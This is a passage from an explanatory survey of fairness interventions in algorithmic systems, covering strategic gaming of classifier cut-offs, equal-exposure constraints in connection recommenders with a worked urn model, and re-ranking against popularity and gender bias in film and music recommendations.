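Suppose a college sets a cut-off of 40 for a mostly qualified group and 70 for a mostly unqualified one. Equal opportunity requires a common cut-off here, because qualified people have the same distribution of scores in both groups. A common cut-off of 45 raises cheating from 16% to 30% in the first group and lowers it from 48% to 30% in the second. A common cut-off of 60 raises cheating to 68% in both.

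In simulations with credit scores, Zhang and colleagues found that fairness rules usually encouraged gaming in one group and discouraged it in the other. But when gaming was very expensive, demographic parity encouraged it among both Black and Hispanic borrowers. The researchers had no data on the costs of gaming, so they had to assume them.

They also examined an institution that anticipates gaming but follows no fairness rule. It moves each group's cut-off away from the level that invites the most cheating, raising it for a mostly unqualified group and lowering it for a mostly qualified one. This can widen an existing gap between the groups. In one simulation, the gap in approval rates between white and Black borrowers who would repay grew from 14 to 36 percentage points, measured on honest scores. The gap can also shrink, for example if both groups are mostly unqualified and gaming is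 easy enough in the advantaged group, because the institution then becomes stricter with that group.

### When a higher score is a real improvement

All these models assume that higher scores don't reflect real improvement. If the applicants scoring in the 50s had raised their scores by paying off debts, and so become creditworthy, the bank's original cut-off of 60 would have worked perfectly. Raising it to 70 would have taken away their reason to improve. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) gives an example in which an institution can avoid all errors if changes are real but must make many if they are fake.

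Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, distinguished gaming from improvement by their causal effects. A change is gaming if it alters the prediction but not the outcome being predicted, and improvement if it alters both. The improvement a rule causes is the average outcome after people respond to it minus the average before.

One example from the literature is a software company that favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better programmers, the rule encourages applicants to improve. If good programmers merely tend to contribute more, extra contributions leave skill unchanged. Past data can show the same correlation in both cases, so a company that trains its classifier only on such data may not know whether it is rewarding improvement or gaming.

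A feature can be worth keeping even if it doesn't cause the outcome. An exam mark doesn't cause knowledge, but a college that looks only at marks will still make students learn if studying is the easiest way to raise them. The designer therefore has to know both which features affect the outcome and how hard it is for people to change each one. Miller, Milli and Hardt proved that any general method for designing rules that produce improvement could also be used to discover the causal structure of the data, so designing such rules is at least as hard as discovering that structure. A rule may fail even when the designer knows all this. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) cites a result that a rule can encourage improvement only if some way of improving brings more benefit for the effort than every way of gaming.

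Fairness rules may also affect whether people really improve. In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), a rule that lowers the disadvantaged group's cut-off and raises the other group's gives the disadvantaged group less reason to improve and the other group more. This effect resembles Coate and Loury's patronizing equilibrium and is more severe when the firm ignores gaming.

### Evidence from Kenya and from US health insurance

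The best field evidence comes from *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), which reports an experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. The researchers built an app that recorded how participants used their phones, much as lenders there do to assess borrowers. They first paid people to change particular habits, to learn how hard each one was to change. Texts were easier to manipulate than calls, and outgoing communication was easier than incoming.

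The researchers then offered rewards of up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings to participants whom the app classified as, for example, high earners. When participants learned how the rule worked, the predictive performance of standard models fell by 23% on average. The performance of a model that gave less weight to easily changed habits fell by about 8%. The experiment shows that a rule can resist gaming by real people, but it measured accuracy and did not test whether the rule placed a greater burden on qualified people.

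The US government faces the same problem on a far larger scale. Its Medicare Advantage programme pays private insurers according to how ill their patients appear, and insurers respond by recording more diagnoses, or more severe ones. *Strategic Feature Selection* (Kaur, Patil and colleagues, 2026) cites a projection that this would cost an extra $40 billion in 2025. In 2024 the agency in charge removed protein-calorie malnutrition and angina from its payment formula to make it less sensitive to such coding.

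Kaur and colleagues argue that removing features only because they are easy to manipulate is usually a mistake. Removing such a feature makes sense when a less manipulable one carries similar information. A manipulable diagnosis may be worth keeping if it predicts costs well and the remaining diagnoses are about as easy to manipulate. Their test used real payment data with simulated manipulation, so it doesn't show what the agency's change achieved.

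Evidence on the social burden and the social gap is much thinner. None of the field studies cited here compared either measure before and after an institution tightened its rule. The theoretical predictions also assume that people know the rule and respond to it optimally, which Milli and colleagues themselves doubt. In user studies, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, found evidence that people misjudge how much each feature counts. Their theory suggests that such mistakes can help or harm the institution. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) points out that the model doesn't apply to features that people can no longer change, such as a past conviction.

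### Who moves first, and how fast

Many companies keep their rules secret and retrain periodically instead of anticipating gaming. In simulations by Björkegren and colleagues, this approach could converge slowly or never. Whether retraining helps depends partly on its speed relative to people's responses, which Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) studied in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*

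If an institution rarely updates its model, people adapt to the current one. If it updates the model faster than people adapt, they do better to consider how the institution will react to their behavior. For example, ride-hailing drivers have occasionally logged off together, waited for the pricing algorithm to raise fares, and logged back on.

In one case that Zrnic and colleagues analysed, a model predicts an outcome from a score. If nobody manipulates their score, the best weight on it is 1. People want high predictions, and everyone can shift their score by up to 2 standard deviations.

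| | Institution updates slowly | Institution updates quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in people's scores | 2 | 1 |
| Weight on the score | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Average rise in predictions | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Institution's avoidable loss | 0.40 | 0.25 |

When the institution updates quickly, people limit how far they shift their scores because a larger shift would make the institution rely on the score less, and both sides end up better off. This requires people to act together, since a single applicant has almost no influence on the next model and so has no reason to limit the shift. The example also leaves out a constant term, which would let the institution cancel a shift that everyone shares by subtracting the same amount from every prediction. In a classification example where only unqualified people inflate their features, both sides again did at least as well when the institution updated quickly.

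Couto, Barsotti and Santos (2025), in *Collective dynamics of strategic classification*, reached a less favourable conclusion about fast adaptation by lenders. They simulated populations of lenders with low, medium or high cut-offs and borrowers who could fake their data cheaply or improve at a higher cost. Successful strategies spread through both populations. Lenders tended to become strict, which forced good borrowers to spend money proving themselves. But when lenders adapted faster, the result could be a state in which unqualified borrowers succeeded by faking.

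Better detection of fakes reduced the burden in these simulations. So did recourse, which means telling rejected applicants what they could do to qualify. When only strict lenders offered recourse, the system could cycle as borrowers improved, lenders relaxed their cut-offs, faking spread, and lenders became strict again. The results of an evaluation of the stricter rule would then depend on when in the cycle it took place.

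## Equal exposure in recommendations of people to connect with

A lender's decision changes one applicant's position, whereas a social network's suggestion of a new contact can affect two people. If they connect, both gain a contact, and both may then use the site more and appear in more suggestions. LinkedIn, a professional network, offers such suggestions under the heading "People You May Know".

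Akpinar, Nandy and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and LinkedIn simulated what happens when a platform gives two groups equal exposure in these lists (*Long-term Dynamics of Fairness Intervention in Connection Recommender Systems*, 2022). They measured outcomes by the average number of connections in each group, assuming that connections are valuable to the people who have them.

### A network of 1,000 members

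The simulated network has 650 majority members and 350 minority members. At the start, each pair of majority members has a 4% chance of being connected, each pair of minority members a 3.2% chance, and each mixed pair a 2.3% chance. The average majority member therefore begins with about 34 connections, 30% more than the average minority member, who has about 26.

The simulation runs for 2,500 steps, and each step has four parts:

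1. Some members request suggestions. Those with more connections do so more often. The average wait is about 595 steps for a member with 34 connections and 657 for one with 26.
2. The system calculates the chance that the requester would connect with each other member. This chance depends on the size of the requester's network, the number of contacts the two people share, and how similar they are.
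3. The system fills a list of 20 with the people the requester is most likely to connect with, subject to any fairness constraint. Higher places count for more, and the top one counts 4.4 times as much as the twentieth.
4. The requester connects with some of the people on the list, which changes the chances in later steps.

Akpinar and colleagues ran the simulation 10 times without a constraint and 10 times with each of two constraints, using the same starting networks, and averaged the results.

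### Two kinds of parity

Let e(d) be person d's expected exposure in a list, and u(d) the chance that the requester would connect with d if shown d. *Parity of exposure*, a form of demographic parity, requires the average of e(d) to be the same in both groups. *Parity of utility* requires the average of u(d) × e(d) to be the same in both groups, so that their members gain connections from the list at the same rate.

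Suppose a system has 100 units of exposure to divide between 65 majority candidates and 35 minority candidates. The requester would connect with 40% of the majority candidates and 30% of the minority candidates.

| Constraint | Exposure, majority | Exposure, minority | Expected connections, majority | Expected connections, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of exposure | 65 | 35 | 26.0 | 10.5 |
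| Parity of utility | 58.2 | 41.8 | 23.3 | 12.5 |

Under parity of exposure, the minority gets 35% of the exposure but only 29% of the connections. Parity of utility raises its share of connections to 35% but slightly lowers the total.

### A gap that grows more slowly

Without a constraint, the majority's lead in average network size grew from 30% to 60%. Majority members started with more connections, so they requested more suggestions, accepted more of them and shared more contacts with other people. Each new connection then increased all three.

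Parity of exposure reduced the majority's share of exposure from 75.5% to 66.3%, close to its 65% share of the membership. The gap in network size still widened, though more slowly than without the constraint. Someone who evaluated the lists only once would have missed this and judged the constraint a success. By the end, minority members had 2.1 more connections on average than they would have had without the constraint. The median was only 1 higher, which suggests that minority members who already had large networks gained the most.

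Parity of utility slowed the widening further, but neither constraint reversed it. Under parity of utility, minority members gained an average of 2.6 extra connections, and the median again rose by 1.

The gap kept growing because both constraints apply within each list and don't change how many lists each group requests or how many suggestions it accepts. Under parity of utility, 65.4% of the people who gained a connection by appearing in a list belonged to the majority, almost exactly the intended share. But each connection also adds one to the requester's network, and the majority received 68.7% of the additions to both sides' networks. About 72% of the successful requesters must have been majority members. For every 1,000 new connections, the majority gained about 720 as requesters and 654 as candidates, or 1,374 of the 2,000 additions.

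### The urn model

To explain why parity of exposure only slows the gap's growth, Akpinar and colleagues analysed a simpler model from research on glass ceilings. *Mutual Information Measure for Glass Ceiling Effect in Preferential Attachment Models* (2023) reports that, in that research, a glass ceiling appears when people tend to connect with those who already have many connections, people prefer their own group, and the groups differ in size.

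In one model of these recommendations, newcomers join a network one at a time, and each belongs to the minority with probability r. The system suggests people in proportion to how many connections they have, so a person with 50 connections comes up ten times as often as a person with 5. This is known as preferential attachment. A majority newcomer connects with probability p₀ if the suggested person is also in the majority, and 1 − p₀ otherwise. A minority newcomer connects with probability p₁ if the suggested person is also in the minority, and 1 − p₁ otherwise. The system keeps making suggestions in the same way until the newcomer makes one connection.

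Let α be the minority's share of the balls. The two groups have equal average networks when α = r.

Under parity of exposure, the system first picks a group, choosing the minority with probability r, and then draws a ball from that group. The chance that a minority newcomer ends up connected to a minority member is

P₁₁ = r p₁ / [r p₁ + (1 − r)(1 − p₁)]

and the chance that a majority newcomer ends up connected to a majority member is

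P₀₀ = (1 − r) p₀ / [(1 − r) p₀ + r(1 − p₀)]

Each newcomer adds two balls. The expected number of new minority balls is r for the newcomers themselves, plus r P₁₁ + (1 − r)(1 − P₀₀) for the people they connect with. As the urn fills, the original balls become a negligible share of the total, so α approaches half of this number. This is the limit theorem that Akpinar and colleagues proved:

α = ½ [1 + r P₁₁ − (1 − r) P₀₀]

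For a minority of 35% and a same-group preference of 0.7 in both groups, the steps are:

- P₁₁ = 0.35 × 0.7 / (0.35 × 0.7 + 0.65 × 0.3) = 0.245 / 0.440 = 0.557
- P₀₀ = 0.65 × 0.7 / (0.65 × 0.7 + 0.35 × 0.3) = 0.455 / 0.560 = 0.8125
- α = ½ (1 + 0.35 × 0.557 − 0.65 × 0.8125) = 0.333

The minority therefore ends up with 33.3% of the connections, against the 35% that equality requires.

Without the constraint, the system draws from the whole urn, so the minority's chance of being suggested is α instead of r. Replacing r with α in P₁₁ and P₀₀ puts α on both sides of the equation. Starting from α = 35% and repeatedly substituting the result into the right-hand side gives 33.3%, 32.7%, 32.4% and eventually 32.2%.

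Even with equal exposure, the minority loses 1.7 percentage points because of the groups' preferences, which is the first number in this sequence. Without the constraint, this loss also reduces the minority's exposure, and that feedback adds another 1.1 points to the loss.

The table shows the same result for 1,000 newcomers after the shares have settled.

| | No constraint | Parity of exposure | Equal average networks |
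|---|---|---|---|
| Minority newcomers | 350 | 350 | 350 |
| Minority members who gain a connection from a newcomer | 294 | 317 | 350 |
| Minority's share of all 2,000 additions | 32.2% | 33.3% | 35% |
| Majority's lead in average network size | 13% | 8% | 0% |

The minority also remains scarce among the best-connected members. In the model's long run without parity of exposure, the ratio of minority to majority members falls by about 46% with each tenfold increase in the number of connections a member has. A similar calculation with parity of exposure gives a fall of about 30%.

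In this model, a minority can catch up with or overtake the majority if its members prefer their own group more strongly than majority members do. If the majority's preference is 0.7, the minority's must be about 0.78 for the two groups to be equal. Parity of exposure has no effect at that point, because the minority already has its proportional share of connections and therefore of suggestions.

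The urn model explains the direction of the simulation's results better than their size. It keeps the chance of accepting a suggestion fixed, whereas in the simulation this chance rises as networks grow. Akpinar and colleagues suggest that this difference may be why the gap in the simulation still seemed to accelerate under the constraints.

### What equal networks would require

Akpinar and colleagues also proved that the urn model reaches equality if the system discards some of the people it draws before suggesting them. The system has to adjust the discard rate as α changes, so that every newcomer, from either group, has a 35% chance of connecting with a minority member.

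In the example, minority members would have to make up 56% of the suggestions to majority newcomers but only 19% of those to minority newcomers. Everyone would see more people from the group they like less, so the share of suggestions accepted would fall from its level under parity of exposure, from 56% to 48% for majority newcomers and from 44% to 38% for minority newcomers. The system could also reach equality by allowing connections only within groups, but Akpinar and colleagues reject this as undesirable.

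The proof assumes that each group makes requests in proportion to its size. To see how much this assumption matters, suppose existing members make the requests instead of newcomers, with the same preferences as before. The table shows the minority's share of new connections under each constraint.

| Minority's share of successful requests | Parity of exposure | Parity of utility |
|---|---|---|
| 28%, as in the simulation | 28.5% | 31.5% |
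| 35% | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| 37.4% | 35.0% | 36.2% |

In this example, raising the minority's share of successful requests from 28% to 35% helps more than switching from parity of exposure to parity of utility. Akpinar and colleagues conclude that platforms need measures aimed at the members who send requests, but did not test any. A platform could, for instance, show suggestions more often to members with small networks, or choose suggestions that these members are more likely to accept.

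Adding more minority members to a network may not be enough to make the minority more visible. In Schaub (2022), *Improving the visibility of minorities through network growth interventions*, even extreme quotas for the share of minority members among newcomers had little effect on the minority's position in rankings unless people also changed whom they connected with.

### What the simulation leaves out

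The results depend on an artificial network and on parameters that Akpinar and colleagues chose. They gave network size and shared contacts ten times as much weight as similarity, and assumed that people with large networks request suggestions more often. They acknowledge that this assumption may not hold everywhere, since a person with a very large network might stop looking for contacts and wait for invitations. Membership is also fixed, so nobody joins, and people whose networks are too small don't leave.

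Also, unlike a real recommender, the simulated system doesn't have to learn from past behaviour. It ranks people with the same formula that determines whether they connect, apart from some random noise.

Perez, Romero and colleagues (2026) did include learning in *How Predicted Links Influence Network Evolution*. They ran six recommenders on a synthetic network with three groups, and either kept each model fixed or retrained it halfway through. The table shows the estimated share of interactions within groups, where a lower share means less segregation.

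| Recommender | Designed for fairness | Without retraining | With retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | No | 75% | 80% |
| Node2Vec | No | 63% | 65% |
| CrossWalk | Yes | 73% | 81% |
| UGE | Yes | 68% | 71% |
| DeBayes | Yes | 64% | 63% |
| FairDrop | Yes | 63% | 61% |

CrossWalk had slightly less segregation than the ordinary GCN model when neither was retrained, but this advantage disappeared after retraining. Node2Vec, which has no fairness component, did about as well as the best fairness methods. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) also found Node2Vec promising, because it was the only one of five recommenders that did not tend to favour people who already had many links. Choosing the right recommender may therefore matter as much as adding a fairness method.

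These figures measure segregation, and one group can still have fewer connections than another in a less segregated network. *Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity* (2026) found that, when there are several groups, an overall comparison of links within and between groups can also miss large differences in exposure between particular groups.

The number of connections is also an imperfect measure, because some contacts are more useful than others. *A causal test of the strength of weak ties* (Rajkumar, Saint-Jacques and colleagues, 2022) used randomised experiments with LinkedIn's connection suggestions to study how weak ties, such as distant acquaintances, affect people's chances of changing jobs. Two groups with equally large networks could still get different opportunities from them.

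### Evidence from real networks

LinkedIn has tested a related fairness rule on its own members. In *Achieving Fairness via Post-Processing in Web-Scale Recommender Systems*, Nandy, DiCiccio and colleagues (2020) compared people who rarely used the site with those who used it often. The frequent users supplied more of the training data, so the model could favour them. The researchers applied a version of equal opportunity for ranked lists, adjusting the scores so that, among people likely to receive an invitation if shown, both groups had the same distribution of ranks.

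In a randomised test, invitations to infrequent users rose by 5.7% and accepted invitations by 4.9%, with no significant change for frequent users. This shows that a constraint on exposure can help real users gain connections without obvious harm to others. But the test compared groups by activity rather than by gender or race, and the results do not show how the effect changed over repeated retraining. Users in both arms also belonged to the same network, so connections made under one version could affect people under the other.

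LinkedIn also lowered the ranking of people who already had many unanswered invitations. VentureBeat's *LinkedIn says it reduced bias in its connection suggestion algorithm* reports that members sent 1% fewer requests as a result, while visits by people receiving invitations rose by 1%. This change spreads attention among individuals without using group membership.

Data from Bluesky, a social network for short posts, support the assumption that a larger network makes people more active. In *Bootstrapping Social Networks*, Balduf, Sokoto and colleagues (2025) studied "starter packs", which are lists of accounts that users can follow with one click. Four weeks after being added to a list, accounts had gained 85% more followers and written 60% more posts than similar accounts not on a list. Accounts on many lists had been more popular before the lists existed, and their lead grew over time.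 List makers chose whom to include, so some of the difference may reflect qualities of the accounts that the comparison did not control for.

Whether a minority loses exposure depends on the network. In *Exposure Inequality in People Recommender Systems*, Fabbri, Croci and colleagues (2021) simulated 20 rounds of recommendations, starting from data on 500,000 users of Tuenti, a Spanish social network. They varied the size of the minority and its preference for its own group. Minorities with a strong same-group preference received more than their proportional share of exposure, and under two of the four recommenders this share kept growing or settled at a higher level. Only minorities that preferred the other group received less than their proportional share.

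This fits the urn model, since the majority in these networks had a weaker same-group preference than the minority, or none. Parity of exposure would have reduced the exposure of most of these minorities. It would also have left inequality within each group unchanged. In one of the networks, the best-connected 1% of minority members received more than three-quarters of the minority's exposure after five rounds.

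Even a real improvement over time can be misleading if the groups change in size. *Recommendation Fairness in Social Networks Over Time* (Cao, Helic and colleagues, 2024) applied recommenders to successive snapshots of three real networks: emails at the energy company Enron, company boards in Norway, and co-authors in computer science. Men's lead in recommendations shrank in all three, but mainly because women's share of the members grew. Relative to the size of each group, the disparity did not shrink, and among the co-authors it grew slightly. The people in these networks never saw the recommendations, so the study doesn't show how people respond to a recommender.

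## Re-ranking to help less popular items and under-represented artists

In the social-network simulation, the gap between groups kept growing under equal exposure, partly because majority members requested more suggestions. This cause is absent when the recommended items are films or songs, so changing the recommended lists affects more of the feedback loop. The usual method is re-ranking. The recommender makes its predictions as before, and a second program reorders the list before users see it. Much of the evidence that an intervention can have a lasting effect comes from simulations of re-ranking, although they rely on simple assumptions about what users choose.

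### How popularity bias grows

Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, simulated the feedback loop without any intervention. They started with MovieLens-1M, a collection of about a million film ratings by 6,040 users, and ran 20 rounds. In each round they trained a recommender, recommended a list of films to each user, and simulated which one the user chose. The chance of choosing a film fell exponentially with its position in the list. They then estimated the rating the user would give the chosen film and added it to the data.

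The test covered three recommenders, including one that simply suggested the most popular films a user hadn't seen. With all three, the average popularity of the recommended films rose and the share of the catalogue that appeared on anyone's list fell.

Their explanation is short. Let D be the number of ratings in the data, K the number of new choices in a round, and θ the amount by which the recommended films are more popular, on average, than the films already in the data. The average popularity of the films in the data then rises by about

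Kθ / (D + K)

Suppose the data contain 1,000 views, users make 100 new choices, and the recommended films have 50 more views on average than the films in the data. Adding these choices raises the average in the data by about 4.5 views. The next model learns from this more popular mix and recommends films that are more popular still.

If re-ranking reduced θ from 50 to 20, the average would still rise, but by only 1.8 per round. Popularity bias stops growing only when θ reaches zero. Mansoury and colleagues expected re-ranking to slow the growth in this way but did not test it.

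The loop also changed the mix of genres in women's profiles more than in men's. Women made up 28% of the users and had supplied 25% of the ratings, so men had largely determined the original average of all users. Women's profiles moved towards that average, which made them more like men's. The simulation changed only the recorded profiles, not anyone's taste, but a recommender trained on those profiles would have less information about what women had originally liked.

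### Two ways to re-rank a list

Both methods below divide items by popularity, most simply into a "short head" of the most popular items and a "long tail" of the rest. Both also have a weight w between 0 and 1. At w = 0 the list is unchanged, and a higher w gives more importance to correcting popularity bias and less to the recommender's predictions.

Suppose a recommender has picked five films for a user whose past viewing was 60% short-head and 40% long-tail:

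| Film | Predicted interest | Category |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | Short head |
| B | 0.8 | Short head |
| C | 0.7 | Short head |
| D | 0.5 | Long tail |
| E | 0.4 | Long tail |

The method called xQuAD builds a new list one film at a time. Each time, it adds the film with the highest value of

(1 − w) × predicted interest + w × bonus

In the simplest version, the bonus is the share of the user's past viewing that belongs to the film's category, and it drops to zero once the list contains a film from that category. With w = 0.6, the steps are:

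1. Film A scores 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.72, the highest value, and takes first place.
2. Short-head films no longer get a bonus, so B scores 0.32. Film D scores 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.44 and takes second place.
3. Neither category has a bonus any more, so B, C and E follow in order of predicted interest.

The new order is A, D, B, C, E. With w = 0.4, D rises only to third place, and with w = 0.2 the order doesn't change.

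Popularity calibration compares the whole list with the user's past viewing. It looks for the list L with the highest value of

(1 − w) × Rel(L) − w × J(P, Q)

Rel(L) is the user's total predicted interest in the films on the list. P is the mix of popularity categories in the user's past viewing, Q is the mix on the list, and J measures the distance between P and Q. The table uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence for J, which is 0 for identical mixes and at most 1. The table also assumes the service has room for three of the five films.

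| List | Short-head share | Total predicted interest | Distance from past viewing | Value at w = 0.4 | Value at w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 100% | 2.4 | 0.237 | 1.35 | 0.82 |
| A, B, D | 67% | 2.2 | 0.003 | 1.32 | 0.88 |
| A, D, E | 33% | 1.8 | 0.052 | 1.06 | 0.69 |

Film D replaces C once w exceeds about 0.46. The list with two long-tail films never wins, because this user mostly watches popular films.

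Calibration has a weakness in a feedback loop because its target, the user's viewing history, is partly shaped by the recommender. If 40 of a user's first 100 films come from the long tail, and the service then offers only short-head films for the next 50 choices, the long-tail share drops to 27%. Calibration introduced at that point would preserve the lower share.

### Fifty rounds of retraining

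Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach (2026), in *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, tested how both methods perform over time. They used four datasets of films, music and product ratings, and compared eight recommendation algorithms and a baseline that recommends the most popular items to everyone. Each simulation ran for 50 rounds. In each round they retrained the algorithm, produced a list of 30 items for every user, re-ranked it, and added one choice per user to the data. They repeated each simulation five times and tried weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

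The datasets differ in how much data the recommender starts with for each user. The last column gives the share of all ratings after 50 rounds that come from simulated choices.

| Dataset | Users | Items | Ratings per user at the start | Simulated share after 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 5,949 | 2,810 | 96 | 34% |
| MovieLens-100k | 887 | 822 | 59 | 46% |
| Epinions | 8,485 | 8,462 | 35 | 59% |
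| Amazon Music | 10,631 | 8,594 | 10 | 84% |

Without re-ranking, popularity bias grew. If a recommender picked items at random, the average item would gain about two ratings per round on MovieLens-1M and one on Epinions. The average popularity of the recommended items rose much faster than that. Most algorithms also concentrated their recommendations on fewer items over time.

On MovieLens-1M, both re-ranking methods recommended films that were less popular than those in the ordinary lists through all 50 rounds, but the re-ranking weight had to be 0.6 or 0.8 for a notable effect. Holzleitner and colleagues illustrate this with BPRMF, which had a strong tendency to recommend popular items, and EASE, a simple and accurate linear model. They call the benefit lasting because they compare each algorithm with and without re-ranking. Popularity bias could still have grown with re-ranking, but by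 less than it did without it.

On Epinions, where users had rated far fewer of the available items, re-ranking sometimes had little effect on popularity bias even at high weights. Results on Amazon Music were similar to those on Epinions, and results on MovieLens-100k were similar to those on MovieLens-1M.

The researchers also measured how much of the long tail the algorithms recommended. Re-ranking also produced a sustained but often modest improvement on this measure, and xQuAD often did better than calibration. To assess fairness, they compared how well an algorithm found popular and less popular items in users' test data. The best combination on three of the four datasets was xQuAD with Mult-VAE, a neural network that was already comparatively fair without re-ranking. With BPRMF on Epinions, fairness could decline over time, and re-ranking did little to prevent this.

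The choice of algorithm therefore matters as well as the choice of re-ranking method. On MovieLens-1M and Epinions, for example, the most accurate algorithms almost never recommended items with very low popularity. Accuracy may be misleading in such a simulation, because the test data in later rounds include choices users made from earlier recommendations.

### What happens if users reject the added items

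This simulation's assumptions about users favour a lasting effect. Users were equally likely to choose any of the 30 items on their list, and they rated everything they chose at about 4 out of 5. If re-ranking added long-tail items to a list, users chose them as readily as the popular ones, and the next model was trained on data that showed demand for them.

Suppose long-tail films fill 3 of the 30 places on an ordinary list and 12 on a re-ranked one. The table shows their share of users' choices if people are less willing to pick them.

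| Chance of choosing a long-tail film, compared with a short-head film | Share of choices, ordinary list | Share of choices, re-ranked list |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10% | 40% |
| Half | 5% | 25% |
| One-fifth | 2% | 12% |

If long-tail films made up 20% of the original data, re-ranking would raise that share in the first two cases. In the last case, re-ranking would only slow the fall in that share, so its effect would be partial rather than lasting.

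Reluctance alone can't produce a reversal in this simulation. Everyone has to choose something in every round, so adding long-tail films to a list always increases how often people choose them. A reversal would require a response that the simulation leaves out, such as users closing the app or the recommender treating a skipped film as evidence against that film.

Uniform choice also ignores rank. A film that re-ranking moves from 31st to 30th place becomes as likely to be chosen as the film at the top. It would be far less likely to be chosen under the rule that Mansoury and colleagues used. Holzleitner and colleagues acknowledge that they simplified users' behaviour and that the feedback may be stronger or weaker in practice.

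### A live test at a Norwegian broadcaster

*Evaluating The Effects of Calibrated Popularity Bias Mitigation* (Klimashevskaia, Elahi and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence on whether real users reject less popular films. The researchers tested popularity calibration on the streaming service of TV 2, a national broadcaster in Norway, from 19 December 2022 to 29 March 2023. Half of the users saw the existing film recommendations and the other half saw a re-ranked version, with more than 10,000 users in each group. The researchers set the weight at 0.9 to make the changes noticeable.

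A preliminary test showed that settings from earlier research didn't suit the service. The researchers first re-ranked the top ten films, but the changes mostly affected the end of the list and too few users scrolled that far, so they re-ranked only the top five. They had also counted the most popular 20% of films as the short head, which made most users look like fans of popular films. Fewer than 30% of users in the test group got a different list, so the researchers reduced the short head to 5%.

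The main test had three phases. In the last one, the program replaced popular films with random long-tail films and ignored predicted interest.

| Phase | Re-ranking | Click-through rate, ordinary list | Click-through rate, re-ranked list | Relative change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short head is top 5% | 24.87% | 25.18% | +1.25% | 0.06 |
| 2 | Short head is top 2.5% | 18.91% | 18.12% | −4.18% | 0.05 |
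| 3 | Random long-tail films | 22.59% | 23.10% | +2.25% | 0.02 |

The researchers expected re-ranking to reduce clicks, but it did so only in the second phase. These differences are small, and the p-values come from one-sided tests. Two-sided tests would roughly double the p-values, leaving only the third result below the usual threshold of 0.05.

Random films did at least as well as films chosen for their predicted interest. Klimashevskaia and colleagues suggest that people may have been curious about films they hadn't seen. If so, the effect might fade as the novelty wears off. The test can't show whether it does, because each phase lasted about a month and used different settings.

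As a group, users with re-ranked lists also watched more different films, 2,884 against 2,545 for the other group in the first phase, and the difference was larger in later phases. However, their recommendations showed them fewer different films, 2,682 against 3,038. The researchers think these users needed to scroll less to find something they wanted. Since they watched more different films than their recommendations showed, some of their viewing must have started elsewhere on the service.

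This test supports some of the assumptions in the simulations, since users did not generally turn away from less popular films, but it doesn't show what happens after retraining. Both groups' lists came from the same underlying recommender, so the researchers could not observe how a model would develop if it learned only from people with re-ranked lists. They also couldn't ensure that the same people kept using the service throughout.

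### Giving women artists more exposure

Re-ranking can also favour a group of creators directly. For *Break the Loop* (2021), Ferraro, Serra and Bauer interviewed nine music artists, seven of them men. The artists generally opposed steering listeners towards particular genres, but all agreed that music services should promote women. Some advised a gradual change, and one warned that listeners might otherwise leave.

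The researchers then studied a common recommender using data from Last.fm, a service that records what people listen to. Women made up 25.4% of the recommended artists, close to their 25.3% share of users' past listening. But they tended to appear much lower on the lists. Counting the top position as 0, the first man appeared at position 0.6 on average and the first woman at 6.8.

Their remedy moves every man down by a fixed number of places. If that number is 7, a woman in 8th place overtakes the men in places 2 to 7 and ties with the man in first. The researchers simulated 20 rounds in which users listened to all of the top ten artists on their lists and the recommender then retrained.

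Moving men down by 7 places raised women's share of recommendations by almost 2 percentage points over their share of past listening, with an average loss in ranking accuracy of 4.9%. Moving men down by 20 places raised women's share by more than 6 points, with an average loss of 15%.

The re-ranking program also changed the position of fewer artists as the rounds went on. Users had listened to more women, so the retrained recommender placed more women near the top by itself. Of the re-ranking results, this comes closest to an intervention that makes itself unnecessary, like the temporary hiring rule in Hu and Chen's model. But Ferraro, Serra and Bauer did not switch the re-ranking off to see whether the gain would remain. They also assumed that users play whatever the service recommends, so every woman the program promoted was certain to gain listeners.

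Ferraro, Ekstrand and Bauer (2024), in *It's Not You, It's Me*, examined that assumption by simulating four kinds of listeners:

- Some play all ten recommended artists.
- Some play each artist with a probability of 50%.
- Some go down the list in order, play each artist with a probability of 50%, and have a 30% chance of stopping after each one. They play the first artist half the time and the tenth only 2% of the time.
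- Some behave like the previous type, but are 10% more likely to play men than other artists.

Over five rounds of retraining, women's exposure depended much more on the re-ranking method than on the type of listener. Moving all men down by 7 places increased women's overall exposure the most. Even moving a single woman to the top of each list increased it more than FA*IR, a more elaborate method that prevents statistically significant under-representation at each position.

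Women's exposure changed little from one round to the next, so re-ranking maintained its benefit even with listeners who favoured men. Their 10% preference for men was mild, though, and the researchers plan to test stronger ones. Recommendations of women were also concentrated on a smaller fraction of artists than recommendations of men, so relatively few women benefited. FA*IR reduced this difference, although it did the least for women's overall exposure.

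Evidence from real listeners is consistent with this. Epps-Darling, Bouyer and Cramer (2020), in *Artist Gender Representation in Music Streaming*, studied one of the largest streaming services and found that women artists had a slightly higher share of recommended listening than of listening that users started themselves. According to Ferraro, Ekstrand and Bauer, this research also found that recommending more tracks by women led to a continuing increase in women's share of the music users chose themselves. A lasting effect requires this response, but Epps-Darling and colleagues did not track how it influenced later recommendations.

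### Do users want gender-debiased recommendations?

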